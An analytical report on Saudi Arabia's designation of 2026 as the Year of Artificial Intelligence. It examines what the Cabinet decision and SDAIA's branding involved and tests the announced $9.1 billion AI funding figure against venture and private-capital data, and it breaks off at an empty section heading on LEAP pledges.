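# Saudi Arabia's Year of Artificial Intelligence, 2026

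## What the Cabinet decided and what it claimed

At its session on 10 March 2026, the Cabinet of Saudi Arabia officially named 2026 the Year of Artificial Intelligence (Year of AI). The same day, the Saudi Press Agency (SPA), the state news agency, published a report on the Kingdom's progress in AI ("the announcement"). It listed as achievements the funding raised by AI companies, data centres, a place in an international ranking, numbers of people trained, AI models, and membership of international bodies. The largest sum in the announcement is $9.1 billion in funding for AI companies.

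The Cabinet's one-line decision is easy to verify, but its list of about a dozen factual claims is harder to check because the claims are of very different kinds and several lack a date or a definition.

### The institutions and plans behind the year

Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy and one of the world's largest oil exporters. In April 2016 its government launched Vision 2030, a programme to reduce the economy's dependence on oil. One original goal was to raise the private sector's share of the economy from 40% to 65% by 2030. The government later added AI to the programme, as an industry that might partly replace oil and as a way to run the state more cheaply.

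Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the King's son and heir, presented Vision 2030 and now holds most of the offices that matter for AI policy. He chaired the session of 10 March as Prime Minister. The Cabinet, formally the Council of Ministers, is the Kingdom's main executive body and serves four-year terms. King Salman reconstituted it in August 2026 and kept every minister in place, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia reconstitutes Cabinet under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman* (2026), so the people who made the decision are also responsible for its follow-up.

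The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), the government's AI body, dates from 2019. In December of that year, the Cabinet made it the main authority for data and AI through Resolution 292, which the law firm Gowling WLG cites in *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*. SDAIA writes rules for AI, runs data systems for the government and promotes AI to the public, jobs that many other countries divide among separate bodies. Abdullah Al-Ghamdi is its president, and the Crown Prince chairs its board.

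The announcement does not mention three other institutions that are important to Saudi AI. The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT) is responsible for the telecoms and technology sector and publishes figures on data centres and the technology workforce. The Public Investment Fund (PIF) is the sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investor with stakes in companies at home and abroad. In May 2025 PIF set up HUMAIN, a company that builds data centres and offers AI models and services. The Crown Prince chairs both PIF and HUMAIN, and much of the Kingdom's commercial AI investment is made through them.

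SDAIA launched the National Strategy for Data and Artificial Intelligence in October 2020. It has six pillars, which SPA lists as ambition, competencies, policies, investment, innovation and ecosystem. The strategy aims to make the Kingdom an international centre for AI, train a workforce, write favourable rules, attract capital, support research, and get ministries and companies to use the technology. Its targets for 2030 were to rank among the top 15 countries in AI, have 20,000 data and AI specialists and 300 start-ups in the field, and attract about $20 billion (75 billion riyals) of domestic and foreign investment.

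### The session of 10 March

The Cabinet met by video conference while Iran was attacking the Kingdom and its neighbours with missiles and drones. Media Minister Salman Al-Dossary gave the outcome to SPA afterwards, and Al Riyadh Daily's *HRH the Crown Prince Chairs Cabinet Session* reproduces the text. Much of it concerns the attacks. The ministers condemned strikes on civilian targets, airports and oil facilities, affirmed the Kingdom's right to deter aggression, and praised its air defences. They then turned to domestic matters, including a national charity campaign and the approach of Flag Day.

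The statement then lists nine decisions. Most are routine, such as memoranda of understanding with bodies in Malaysia, Hungary, San Marino, Bahrain and Qatar, and agreements with Syria and Uruguay to protect investments. The eighth creates a royal institute for anthropology and cultural studies. The ninth reads in full: "Approving the designation of 2026 as the Year of Artificial Intelligence."

The $9.1 billion figure for AI company funding does not appear in the Cabinet statement, which contains no figures about AI. The financial news site Argaam's same-day report, *Saudi Cabinet names 2026 'Year of AI'* (2026), gives no funding figure either. The figure comes from the announcement carried in Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Emerges as AI Powerhouse under Vision 2030*, which says in one sentence that government spending on emerging technologies rose by more than 56% in 2024 and that AI companies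 secured $9.1 billion in funding. The wording leaves it unclear whether the companies secured that funding in 2024. The announcement also doesn't list the companies or define "funding", which could include share sales, loans, state grants and pledges that investors have yet to pay.

Newspapers then linked the figure more closely to the decision. The Saudi Gazette wrote, in a report that Zawya republished, that the designation reflects growing momentum in a sector where companies operating in the Kingdom have secured "about $9.1 billion". Unlike SPA's English text, this wording makes the amount approximate and includes companies based on whether they operate in the Kingdom, so a foreign company with a Saudi office might count. Readers of this version could easily think the figure was part of what the Cabinet had approved.

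Arab News' *Saudi Arabia designates 2026 the Year of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats SPA's list almost word for word. It adds a comment from Muhammad Khurram Khan, a professor of cybersecurity at King Saud University, who praised the rise in the rankings, the investment and the training numbers but offered no separate data on any of them. Because these reports lead back to one SPA text, the wide circulation of the $9.1 billion figure is little evidence that it is right.

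### What naming a year does

Saudi Arabia has named its years since 2020, and the Ministry of Culture was responsible for them until 2026. Arab News' *2025 named 'Year of Handicrafts' to showcase Saudi artisan talents worldwide* (2024) lists the themes: Arabic Calligraphy in 2020 (extended into 2021 because of the COVID-19 pandemic), Saudi Coffee in 2022, Arabic Poetry in 2023, the Camel in 2024 and Handicrafts in 2025. All of these themes come from national heritage. The ministry said the Year of Handicrafts was meant to promote pride in national identity and support artisans.

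The handicrafts year is the best guide to what such a designation involves in practice. The Cabinet approved the name on 17 September 2024. Prince Badr bin Abdullah bin Farhan, the culture minister, thanked the Cabinet and explained why the theme mattered. According to Saudipedia's *The Year of Handicrafts 2025* (2026), the ministry opened a website on 1 January 2025 describing the year's aims and providing a guide to its logo. Over the following months, the ministry ran a hackathon (a short contest in which teams develop ideas) on the design and marketing of crafts. A video competition offered a first prize of 10,000 riyals, about $2,700, for a thirty-second film of a craftsman at work. A fashion contest drew 235 applicants and took 25 of them to its final stage. Activities like these can give a trade publicity and some new contacts, but they are small compared with the sums in the AI announcement.

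The Year of AI began much like earlier years in the series. The Cabinet approved the name, and Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA President* reports that Al-Ghamdi thanked the King and the Crown Prince and called on public and private institutions to take part. SDAIA released a logo and a guide within the month. But AI was the first theme from outside Saudi heritage, and the first run by a technology authority. The change may last, because on 28 July 2026 the Cabinet named 2027 the Year of Water, as the news site Sada reported in *مجلس الوزراء يوافق على تسمية عام 2027 بعام الماء* (2026). The minister of environment, water and agriculture welcomed the choice in terms close to Al-Ghamdi's, and Almowaten's *وزير البيئة* (2026) quotes him on the Kingdom's leadership in global water security.

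The timing was also unusual. The Cabinet named the handicrafts year fifteen weeks before it began and the water year five months before, but it named the Year of AI almost ten weeks into 2026. The Saudi fiscal year follows the calendar year, so the 2026 state budget was already in force and ministries were working to plans made without the designation in mind. Several large AI projects were also public by then. Middle East AI News' *Saudi designates 2026 as Year of Artificial Intelligence* lists five initiatives from the first weeks of the year, including a compulsory AI curriculum for universities and accession to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that the OECD hosts. The Cabinet's decision cannot have caused any of these, and some later projects that carry the year's logo would also have gone ahead without the designation.

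### Whether the decision carries a budget, a duty or a target

The Cabinet statement announces no funding, obligations or targets for the Year of AI. Such statements summarise resolutions, so the full resolution could contain instructions to ministries. That looks unlikely, because SDAIA's guide explains how ministries can take part but mentions no duty to act and no fund to draw on.

SDAIA's *The Year of Artificial Intelligence 2026 Brand Guidelines* (2026) presents the year as an initiative that SDAIA proposed "as part of its mandate to highlight the Kingdom's efforts" in AI. The first aim is to raise public awareness. Five goals follow: global leadership, digital empowerment, economic impact, national capabilities, and awareness and partnerships. None has a numerical target or a deadline. The economic impact goal, for example, is to stimulate innovation and technology start-ups and contribute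 to the growth of the digital economy, which almost any outcome would satisfy.

Public bodies, companies and charities are "encouraged" to contribute, and SDAIA suggests ten ways to do so. Some, such as hackathons, conferences and awareness campaigns, would be familiar from the handicrafts year. Another is to align existing plans and projects with the year's objectives and highlight the AI in them, which requires no new project. The guide's strictest rules are about the logo, which participants may not stretch, rotate or recolour. The English text calls the guide a "primary reference" for participants, while the Arabic calls it an advisory one (*marji' istirshadi*). *SDAIA Issues Year of Artificial Intelligence 2026's Guidelines to Unify National Efforts*, SDAIA's press release in Al Riyadh Daily, goes further and calls it a "national roadmap", but the guide lacks the milestones and division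 of responsibilities that one would expect of a roadmap.

The consultancy DGA Group, in *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), reads the decision more generously, as a sign of "a government-wide refocusing of priorities and spending", and points to the many AI policies and drafts that SDAIA and other regulators issued in the following months. This is plausible as a description of the government's direction. Saudi ministries can act on a signal from the Crown Prince without any legal text behind it, and 2026 was probably a good year for officials to seek approval for AI projects. But the policies are separate instruments with their own legal basis. For example, SDAIA could have issued its April 2026 national framework for managing AI risks without the designation, because it published the framework, as Gowling WLG notes, under Resolution 292, the Cabinet decision of 2019.

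So there is no official standard by which the Year of AI could succeed or fail. What remains open to checking is the announcement.

### The claims in the announcement

The table lists the claims and the details missing from SPA's text. The following sections discuss most of the claims in the same order.

| Subject | Claim in the announcement | Missing detail |
|---|---|---|
| Private money | AI companies secured $9.1 billion in funding | Period, companies, type of funding |
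| Public money | Government spending on emerging technologies rose by more than 56% in 2024 | Amount in riyals, share that went to AI |
| Computing | The Kingdom launched the Shaheen III supercomputer and the Hexagon data centre, "the world's largest government data facility", with 480 megawatts | How much of Hexagon exists and operates |
| Ranking | 14th in the 2025 Global AI Index | Indicators and weights behind the rank |
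| Training | More than 11,000 specialists trained; over one million participants in SAMAI | Length and content of courses, meaning of "specialist" |
| AI models | "A leading position in the Arab world" in model development | Models, tests and rivals in the comparison |
| Government data | The National Data Lake integrates more than 430 government systems | Kind of data, degree of integration, use |
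| International bodies | First Arab member of the Global Partnership on AI; host of a UNESCO-sponsored centre for AI research and ethics in Riyadh | Effect on how Saudi bodies use AI |

In the table, Shaheen III is a research computer at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, on the Red Sea coast, and Hexagon is SDAIA's data centre for government use in Riyadh. The size of a data centre is usually measured by the electrical power it can supply, in megawatts, and planned, built and operating capacity can differ widely. Middle East AI News called the government data centre "planned" in its report on the Cabinet's decision, whereas SPA wrote of its launch. SAMAI is SDAIA's programme to teach basic AI skills to the public, and the newspaper Okaz gives its full name as "One Million Saudis for AI". The million in the announcement therefore matches the number in the programme's name.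 That is no reason to doubt the count, but SDAIA was always going to track enrolment more closely than any other figure.

The claims differ in how far an outsider can check them. Public records confirm membership of the Global Partnership on AI and a country's rank in a published index, though not necessarily what the rank means. For the training numbers, Hexagon and the National Data Lake, the main source is SDAIA, which runs all three and also proposed the year that the figures were meant to support. The $9.1 billion should be partly checkable, since investors and research firms publish records of many deals, but checking it requires knowing which deals the total includes.

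SPA did not compare its figures with the strategy's targets for 2030, but some of them can be compared. Ranking 14th would already meet the goal of a top-15 place, if that goal refers to the Global AI Index. The 11,000 specialists are a little over half of the planned 20,000. The $9.1 billion would be a little under half of the planned $20 billion, but only if "funding" for AI companies and "investment" in data and AI cover the same kind of money. The announcement gives no figure to compare with the target of 300 start-ups.

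## Official announcements: what has been done under the name

Between March and early December 2026, SDAIA and other Saudi bodies used the Year of AI name for a logo, hackathons, training camps, a guide for companies and a series of university events. Some began only after the Cabinet met on 10 March, but organisers had started or scheduled others months earlier. Judging what the designation added therefore requires knowing both when work on each project began and when its organisers started using the name.

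### The logo and the hashtag

SDAIA released the logo on 11 March, the day after the Cabinet's decision. It combines a palm tree, the national emblem, with the letters "AI". According to SPA, the green is the colour of the Saudi flag and the blue symbolises digital technology. SDAIA also launched an official hashtag, #SaudiAIYear, and an Arabic counterpart that means "Year of Artificial Intelligence". Given how quickly the logo appeared, SDAIA had probably prepared it before the Cabinet met, which fits SDAIA's account that it proposed the year.

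Arab News reported that SDAIA unveiled the logo "after it was approved by the Cabinet". "It" probably refers to the name of the year rather than the logo's design, since the Cabinet statement mentions only the name.

SDAIA's brand guidelines set a minimum size for the logo (50 millimetres in print, 150 pixels on screen) and a preferred position in the top right corner. SDAIA also supplied a background pattern of computer chips, servers and local ornament. Any organisation can download the files from SDAIA's website, so the logo on a poster is evidence that the organiser wanted to take part, but not that the event was funded under the designation or held because of it.

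### The calendar

The table lists the main activities of 2026 by date, including some from before the decision. "Earlier" marks projects that began before 10 March and that SPA or the press later presented alongside the designation. "Planned" marks events that fell after the decision but which their organisers had already scheduled or hold regularly. "New" marks activities that appeared after the decision and that the organisers or the press linked to it.

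| Date in 2026 | Activity | Organiser | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Start of work on the Hexagon data centre | SDAIA | Earlier |
| February | Agreements with 14 universities on AI teaching | SDAIA | Earlier |
| 11 March | Logo and hashtag, followed by the brand guidelines | SDAIA | New |
| 12 March | AI training camps announced, to start in April | Tuwaiq Academy | Probably planned |
| 10–11 April | Seventh Health Systems Innovation Hackathon | Dr. Sulaiman Al Habib Medical Group and partners | Planned |
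| June | Launch of the AI Hackathon for People with Disabilities | King Salman Center for Disability Research | New, within a planned conference |
| 27 July | Guide to AI adoption for technology companies | Communications, Space and Technology Commission | New |
| August–September | LEAP and DeepFest | MCIT, SDAIA and others | Planned |
| 14–17 September | UNESCO Global Forum on the Ethics of AI | UNESCO and SDAIA | Probably planned |
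| 15–17 September | Fourth Global AI Summit | SDAIA and HUMAIN | Planned, then moved to 2027 |
| 19 November | Year of AI programme in universities | SDAIA | New |

Hexagon is the clearest example of an earlier project. SDAIA broke ground on it in January, Middle East AI News reported, and two months later SPA listed it among the achievements published with the Cabinet's decision. The compulsory AI curriculum for universities also predates the decision. SDAIA signed agreements on it with 14 public and private universities in February.

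The health hackathon had an even longer history, with six earlier editions. Its organisers included a private hospital group, SDAIA, the Ministry of Health and Harvard University. Ajel News' *Health Systems Innovation Hackathon Preparations Complete* (2026) nevertheless describes the seventh edition as "aligning with" the Cabinet's designation. That phrase would be true of any AI-related event held in 2026.

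Tuwaiq Academy, a training centre in Riyadh, is a harder case. On 12 March, two days after the decision, it announced AI camps for students, graduates and professionals, with registration already open. The academy had probably planned the camps before the decision and timed the publicity to match, since two days is very little time to design courses, find teachers and open registration. Ismail (2026) adds to the confusion in *Tuwaiq Academy launches AI training programs as 2026 named ‘Year of AI’* by writing that the academy itself had declared the year.

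Two of the newer items came from bodies outside SDAIA. One is a guide to AI adoption, published in July by the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), which regulates the technology sector. The guide is for executives and product managers. It begins with a self-assessment in which a company rates its readiness in five areas, including data, infrastructure, skills and organisational culture. The company then uses the result to choose projects and decide their size. CST (2026) wrote that publication "coincides with" the designation. It also gave the sector's rapid change as a reason for writing the guide, which companies could use in any year.

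The King Salman Center for Disability Research opened its hackathon in June to develop AI tools for daily life, healthcare, education and access to pilgrimage sites. According to Arab News' *Riyadh AI hackathon aims to transform lives of people with disabilities* (2026), this too "coincides with" the Year of AI. The hackathon is part of the centre's seventh international conference on disability and rehabilitation, so it had a venue and an audience regardless of the national theme. The theme may have led the organisers to choose AI, but they could also have chosen it in 2026 without prompting.

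LEAP, an annual technology conference, is better known for the sums that companies pledge to invest there. On its fourth day, 3 September, MCIT and its partners also launched a group of academies and centres of excellence, which the ministry described in *LEAP 2026 Sees Announcement of Global Initiatives, Academies to Empower National Capabilities* (2026). DeepFest, an AI festival that SDAIA organises, took place in the same season. Both are regular events, and Riyadh would very likely have hosted them even if 2026 had not been named the Year of Artificial Intelligence.

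### The Global AI Summit

The GAIN summit, which should have been SDAIA's main international event of 2026, did not take place that year. SDAIA held the previous edition in Riyadh in 2024. In November 2025 it announced the fourth for 15–17 September 2026, under the patronage of the Crown Prince, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s AI authority announces details of 2026 GAIN summit* (2025). Ajel News' *King Salman Chairs Cabinet Session* (2025) reports that the Cabinet welcomed the summit the same month, almost four months before the Cabinet named the Year of AI.

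The organisers were already promoting the summit by then. In the first week of March 2026 they took a pavilion at a large mobile technology fair in Spain, where they presented their plans for September. Leaders MENA's *GAIN Unveils 4th Edition Vision in Barcelona Ahead of Riyadh Summit* (2026) names HUMAIN as SDAIA's partner in the event. The summit had a date, a royal patron and a corporate partner before 10 March, so it did not result from the designation, although it would have made an obvious centrepiece for the year.

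On 6 August, less than six weeks before the opening, SDAIA moved the summit to 7–9 September 2027. It said the summit's international partners had jointly asked for more time to consult on the programme because AI was developing so quickly, according to Arab News' *SDAIA reschedules fourth Global AI Summit to September 2027* (2026). This is possible, since speeches and panels on AI date fast, but a year is a long delay for that problem, and new developments could overtake the programme just as easily in 2027. The summit therefore produced no declarations or agreements in 2026, and its next edition will fall in the Year of Water.

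Riyadh hosted a different international meeting in the same week, the fourth UNESCO Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, from 14 to 17 September. SDAIA organised it with UNESCO. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Delegations Arrive in Riyadh for UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics* (2026) reports the preparations. The forum is easy to confuse with the summit because SDAIA ran both, each was a fourth edition, and their dates originally overlapped. The difficulty of holding both at once may have contributed to the decision to move the summit, though SDAIA gave only the partners' request as its reason.

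Five days after news of the postponement, the Cabinet presented the forum as a sign of the Kingdom's advanced position in international dialogue on new technologies, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *الرياض تستضيف الحوار العالمي حول أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Representatives of governments and international organisations met there to discuss the risks and ethics of AI. UNESCO had run three earlier editions, and a meeting of this size normally needs a host long in advance, so Riyadh had probably agreed to host it before March.

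At the opening, Al-Ghamdi said that the Kingdom had launched more than 40 academic programmes in AI since the start of the year, a figure Akhbaar24 used in its headline, *40 برنامجًا أكاديميًا للذكاء الاصطناعي منذ بداية العام*. The count starts in January, so it may include programmes launched in the ten weeks before the designation. Universities also tend to need many months to approve a new course, so much of the work behind these programmes probably dates from 2025.

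### The university programme

On 19 November, newspapers reported that SDAIA had launched a "Year of Artificial Intelligence initiative" in the Kingdom's universities. Of the activities under the name, this one seems the most likely to have resulted from the Year of AI. It includes seminars, panel discussions, training workshops, interactive booths and consultations with specialists. Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA Launches Year of Artificial Intelligence Initiative Across Universities in Saudi Arabia* (2026) lists its aims as spreading knowledge of AI, developing skills, promoting responsible use, and turning academic ideas and projects into working solutions.

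The formats suit the first two aims much better than the last. In a seminar or workshop, a student can learn what a language model does and where it goes wrong. Turning a student project into a product usually takes money, computing time and months of supervision, and a consultation is at most a first step towards getting them.

SDAIA had already agreed with 14 universities in February to add AI to the curriculum, so the November programme builds on existing relationships. But its name and format are new, and SDAIA probably would not have launched it in this form without the designation. The programme's effect in 2026 is limited because only six weeks of the year remained, and universities spend part of that time on examinations. Any lasting effect on students would come in 2027 or later.

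### How far the announcements can be trusted

An official announcement is good evidence of who is responsible for a project and when they made it public, fair evidence that they meant to carry it out, and weaker evidence that they did. For example, a list of the year's events compiled in the spring from SDAIA's own statements would have included the three-day Global AI Summit, which never happened. Much of the other coverage also dates from before or at the start of the activity. Ajel News reported that preparations for the health hackathon were complete, and Arab News reported the launch of the disability hackathon. Both reports came too early to cover which ideas won or whether anyone went on to use them.

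Announcements cannot show whether a programme had any effect. To learn whether the university programme improves students' skills, SDAIA would have to test them before and after, and preferably compare them with students at universities that had yet to take part. Attendance figures are a poor substitute for such tests. In *مؤتمرات 2026.. المملكة ترسخ مكانتها في عالم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), the newspaper Alyaum wrote that the year's AI conferences and forums had drawn thousands of participants and made the Kingdom a world arena for debate about AI. The attendance is plausible, since Riyadh hosts large technology conferences every year. But a total for 2026 does not distinguish people who came because of the Year of AI from those who would have come anyway, or show what any of them did afterwards.

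As with the $9.1 billion figure, the number of press reports adds little evidence. The Arab News account of the logo and Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA Unveils Logo for Saudi Arabia's Year of Artificial Intelligence 2026* share whole phrases, including "integrates symbolism in its elements". What's On Saudi Arabia's *Saudi Arabia declares 2026 as the Year of Artificial Intelligence* cites Arab News, which cites SPA.

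Arabic and English newspaper reports on the university programme were almost certainly based on the same official text. Al-Madina's *انطلاق مبادرة «سدايا» لعام الذكاء الاصطناعي بالجامعات* (2026) appeared shortly after midnight on 19 November and described a package of *nadawat 'ilmiyya*, a common Arabic term for academic seminars. That afternoon Asharq Al-Awsat wrote in English of "scientific seminars", a literal translation that an English-speaking reporter would be unlikely to choose for events about skills and responsible use. Hassan (2026), in *SDAIA launches Year of Artificial Intelligence initiative in universities*, added a cybersecurity professor's opinion, given on the day of the launch, that the programme reflects the Kingdom's commitment to use AI to diversify the economy.

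A university's published workshop timetable or a foreign delegate's description of a session would be better confirmation, because each source has first-hand knowledge of the event. The UNESCO forum is better supported than most items in the table because an international organisation shared responsibility for it.

### Coordination or branding

SDAIA argues that the designation helps many organisations work towards the same goals. In its press release on the guidelines, carried by Al Riyadh Daily, it promises to coordinate AI programmes "within a structured national framework that ensures alignment among entities". Al-Ghamdi spoke of creating "national momentum". The argument has some merit, since Saudi ministries, regulators and state companies all run AI projects. A shared theme also costs very little and gives officials who have so far ignored AI a reason to take it up.

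The trade press put more weight on attention. Middle East AI News called the designation "a clear signal" that the Kingdom's AI plans remained in place despite the year's extraordinary difficulties. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Saudi Arabia Doubles Down on AI Ambitions* likewise presented it as a renewed commitment during the regional conflict. Missiles were falling on the Gulf in March, so foreign partners had good reason to wonder whether Saudi Arabia would still spend on data centres. A public Cabinet decision was an easy way to reassure them, though it is impossible to tell from the decision itself how far it did so.

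The best evidence that the year is mainly branding is SDAIA's own guide, titled *Brand Guidelines*, which gives about two thirds of its 28 numbered pages to the logo, colours, typeface and their use. SDAIA told organisations that the year was an opportunity "to showcase their achievements" and "strengthen their institutional presence". One of the guide's ten suggestions is to publish success stories in support of "a national narrative". SDAIA also asked for activities that fit an organisation's field and bring "clear added value", but the reason it gave was publicity, that such activities contribute to a unified national image in the media.

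The AI Museum's *DeepFest 2026*, an entry on a Loughborough University website, says the festival presents national AI strategy as "a civilisational project under monarchic technocratic authority". The comment is about DeepFest, not the Year of AI, but SDAIA organises the festival and proposed the Year of AI, and both display the state's achievements.

The record so far fits the branding account better than the coordination account. Several organisations outside SDAIA took up the name, but coordination would require more, such as two ministries merging overlapping projects or a regulator changing its plans to fit a common schedule. None of the activities in the table is of this kind. SDAIA also allowed its own summit to be postponed beyond 2026, which would be an odd choice if it were using the year to organise other people's work, although the summit's partners had a say in the decision.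 Branding can still serve SDAIA's first stated aim, which was to raise public awareness of AI. Surveys that asked the same questions before and after 2026 could test whether awareness rose, but it would be hard to separate the campaign's effect from that of AI products people were already using.

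## Investment and spending records: the $9.1 billion

SDAIA does not appear to have said publicly what the $9.1 billion includes, what period it covers or which companies received it. The sum is about 39 times the venture capital funding (money that investors pay for shares in young private companies) that the data firm MAGNiTT recorded for Saudi AI companies in 2025. Both figures could be accurate only if the official one also counts other kinds of money, such as loans, state capital or foreign companies' spending on Saudi projects.

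### Where the figure comes from

The figure can be traced no further back than SPA's text of 10 March, and the version Al Riyadh Daily printed doesn't make clear which year the funding is from. The trade publication CXO Insight ME wrote that AI companies operating in the Kingdom "have secured" the money, which could mean in one year or over the whole period since 2019. The report on Zawya has nearly the same wording, so the phrase about companies operating in the Kingdom probably comes from SPA and not from a newspaper's rewriting.

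The website AI in Arabia adds that the funding dates from 2025 and covers 70 transactions. Neither detail is in SPA's text. They may come from a second official statement, but the site does not identify one. The year is probably right, because an announcement made in March 2026 would probably use figures for 2025, and 2024 was a poor year for Saudi start-ups.

SDAIA had published a similar figure before. Its September 2024 report, *State of AI in Saudi Arabia*, put the funds attracted by Saudi AI companies in 2023 at $1.7 billion and cited Crunchbase, according to Ajel's *SDAIA Report*. Crunchbase is a commercial database of companies and their fundraising, including loans and grants as well as share sales. The trade press immediately repeated the number, as in MEED's *Saudi companies attract $1.7bn in AI funding* (2024).

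The $9.1 billion looks like a later value of the same indicator, because the wording is similar and SDAIA has a role in both texts. If so, funding rose more than fivefold in two years, and anyone with a Crunchbase subscription could try to reproduce the total. But SDAIA may have changed its source or widened its definition between the two figures, in which case comparing them would not measure growth.

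### Comparison with records of deals

EnterpriseAM's *MENA AI funding hits USD 858 mn in 2025* reports that Saudi AI companies raised $235 million in 68 transactions in 2025, according to MAGNiTT, which counts venture deals across the Middle East and North Africa. Of this, $170 million went to "AI-native" companies, whose core operations depend on AI, and $65 million to companies that use AI to improve other products. Funding rose 248% from 2024 and the number of transactions rose 79%, so the announcement is right that investment grew quickly. But it grew from a low base, since a 248% increase implies only about $68 million in 2024.

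MAGNiTT's deal count is much closer to the official figure than its dollar total is. The official figures, $9.1 billion across 70 deals, average $130 million per deal. MAGNiTT's average is about $3.5 million, which is plausible for a market of mostly early-stage companies. The official count may include much the same small deals plus a few enormous ones. If 68 of the 70 were MAGNiTT's, for example, the other two would have to average about $4.4 billion. The similar counts could also be a coincidence, and only a list of the 70 deals would show which explanation is right.

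MAGNiTT surely misses some transactions, because companies do not always disclose what they raise, but it would have to miss 97% of the money for that alone to explain the gap. Its coverage seems much better than that. It recorded a $250 million round by Xpanceo, a company elsewhere in the region, which was more than its total for all Saudi AI companies that year. It also recorded $96 million raised by Saudi companies in 29 transactions in the first half of 2025, according to EnterpriseAM's *Saudi startups ranked second in MENA for AI funding in 1H 2025* (2025). They therefore raised $139 million in the second half, a much smaller increase than the official figure would require.

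The venture funding totals for all sectors are also too small to account for the $9.1 billion. The Saudi Venture Capital Company, a state-backed investor that publishes market data, reported $1.66 billion of venture funding in the Kingdom in 2025. The $9.1 billion is about 5.5 times that. MAGNiTT's figures imply a total of around $3.9 billion across all sectors in the region, since AI's $858 million was 22% of the total.

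The $9.1 billion is even harder to reconcile with all-sector start-up funding if it is dated to 2024. Saudi start-ups in all sectors raised $700 million that year in 186 transactions, according to a count by the investment platform Wamda, reported by EnterpriseAM.

Private capital is a broader category than venture funding and normally also includes company buyouts and private lending. The Saudi Venture Capital Company put foreign private capital in the Kingdom at $5.3 billion in 2025, about 60% of the total, according to Arab News' *International investors deploy $5.3bn into Saudi Arabia’s private markets in 2025* (2026). That implies a total of roughly $8.9 billion, which is close to $9.1 billion, probably by coincidence, because the company's report came out almost four months after the announcement. If the official figure measured the same kind of money, AI companies would have received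 all of it, leaving none for property, healthcare, retail or any other business.

| What was counted | Compiler | Year | Amount | $9.1 billion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture funding, Saudi AI companies | MAGNiTT | 2025 | $235 million | 39 |
| Funding of Saudi start-ups, all sectors | Wamda | 2024 | $700 million | 13 |
| Saudi venture funding, all sectors | Saudi Venture Capital Company | 2025 | $1.66 billion | 5.5 |
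| Venture funding in the region, all sectors | Derived from MAGNiTT | 2025 | About $3.9 billion | 2.3 |
| Saudi private capital, all sectors | Derived from Saudi Venture Capital Company | 2025 | About $8.9 billion | 1.0 |

SDAIA's earlier figure has the same problem on a smaller scale. Wamda's data imply that all Saudi start-ups raised about $2.3 billion in 2023, of which $1 billion was debt. Without the debt, the total across all sectors was between $1.2 billion and $1.3 billion, less than the $1.7 billion that SDAIA reported for AI alone. So the indicator probably already covered more than venture capital in 2024. It may have included loans, or companies that MAGNiTT and Wamda would not count as AI companies or start-ups.

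Larger official totals do not help test the claim. Arab News' *How Saudi Arabia became a global AI economy player* (2026) reports that the digital economy reached 522 billion riyals ($139.2 billion) in 2025, about 16% of gross domestic product. Although the headline refers to AI, the figure covers digital activity in general, most of which would exist without AI companies. The digital economy had already reached 297 billion riyals in 2017, two years before the government founded SDAIA.

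### What could fill the gap

State capital for HUMAIN, PIF's AI company, is one of the likelier explanations. An official total would count a large payment from PIF to HUMAIN as funding, but a venture database would normally leave it out because no outside investor is buying shares in a start-up. Two or three such payments could account for most of the $9.1 billion while adding little to the number of deals. However, SPA mentions no such payment, so the only support for this explanation is that it would fit the figures.

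HUMAIN's best-known sums are mostly money it would spend or invest, rather than funding it has received. AI in Arabia credits it with $23 billion of technology partnerships and a $10 billion venture fund. In a partnership with a supplier, HUMAIN mostly pays for equipment and services, and the fund is meant for technology companies around the world. Much of this money would therefore leave HUMAIN, and some would leave the country. TRENDS MENA reported that Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, also announced plans to buy a "significant minority stake" in HUMAIN. If the purchase goes ahead and the shares are newly issued, the payment would be real funding for an AI company, though it would come from another state-controlled company.

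Debt could explain another large part of the $9.1 billion. In September 2025 the region's start-ups raised $3.5 billion across 74 deals, a record that Arab News attributes to very large credit facilities for Saudi financial technology companies. A credit facility lets a company borrow as needed, in this case often to lend to its own customers. Many such companies use machine learning to decide who gets a loan, so a broad definition could count them as AI companies. But even if the whole $3.5 billion went to companies that SDAIA counted, more than $5 billion would remain unexplained.

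Data centres are expensive enough that they could account for the rest of the $9.1 billion. HUMAIN agreed a $3 billion project with AirTrunk, a data-centre company owned by the investment firm Blackstone, according to TRENDS MENA. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, planned to spend $5.3 billion in the Kingdom, according to Deloitte's review of Gulf wealth funds and AI. Together, the two projects come to $8.3 billion. There is no sign that SDAIA added them together, and AWS announced its plan in 2024, but a few projects of this size would be enough to reach the total. Loans made after the announcement, such as those in Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026), cannot be part of that total.

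AWS would also count as an AI company "operating in the Kingdom" if SDAIA reads those words broadly. It is unclear whether the total would then include what such a company spends in Saudi Arabia or what it raises from investors worldwide. SDAIA is unlikely to have counted worldwide fundraising consistently, because the largest American companies could each have raised more than $9.1 billion.

The direction of payment can be unclear, as with the American chip company Groq. MCIT lists it with $1.5 billion among the foreign companies that made landmark announcements at LEAP. But Abdullah Alswaha, the communications minister, said in September 2026 that the Kingdom had been an early supporter of Groq and had invested in it, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. So at least some money went from Saudi Arabia to Groq. A total labelled "AI investment" could include both foreign money coming into the Kingdom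 and Saudi money going out.

On one day of LEAP in 2025, companies and public bodies announced more than $14.9 billion of AI investments and projects. SDAIA's figure for the whole year is only $9.1 billion, so it must exclude some or all such announcements.

The $9.1 billion is most likely a mixture of ordinary venture deals, debt and a few large transactions involving state-owned or foreign companies. If so, it is a defensible estimate of the money connected with AI companies in Saudi Arabia. But many readers would take "AI companies secured $9.1 billion in funding" to mean that private investors put that much into Saudi AI start-ups, which would be wrong.

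### Pledged, committed and paid money at LEAP

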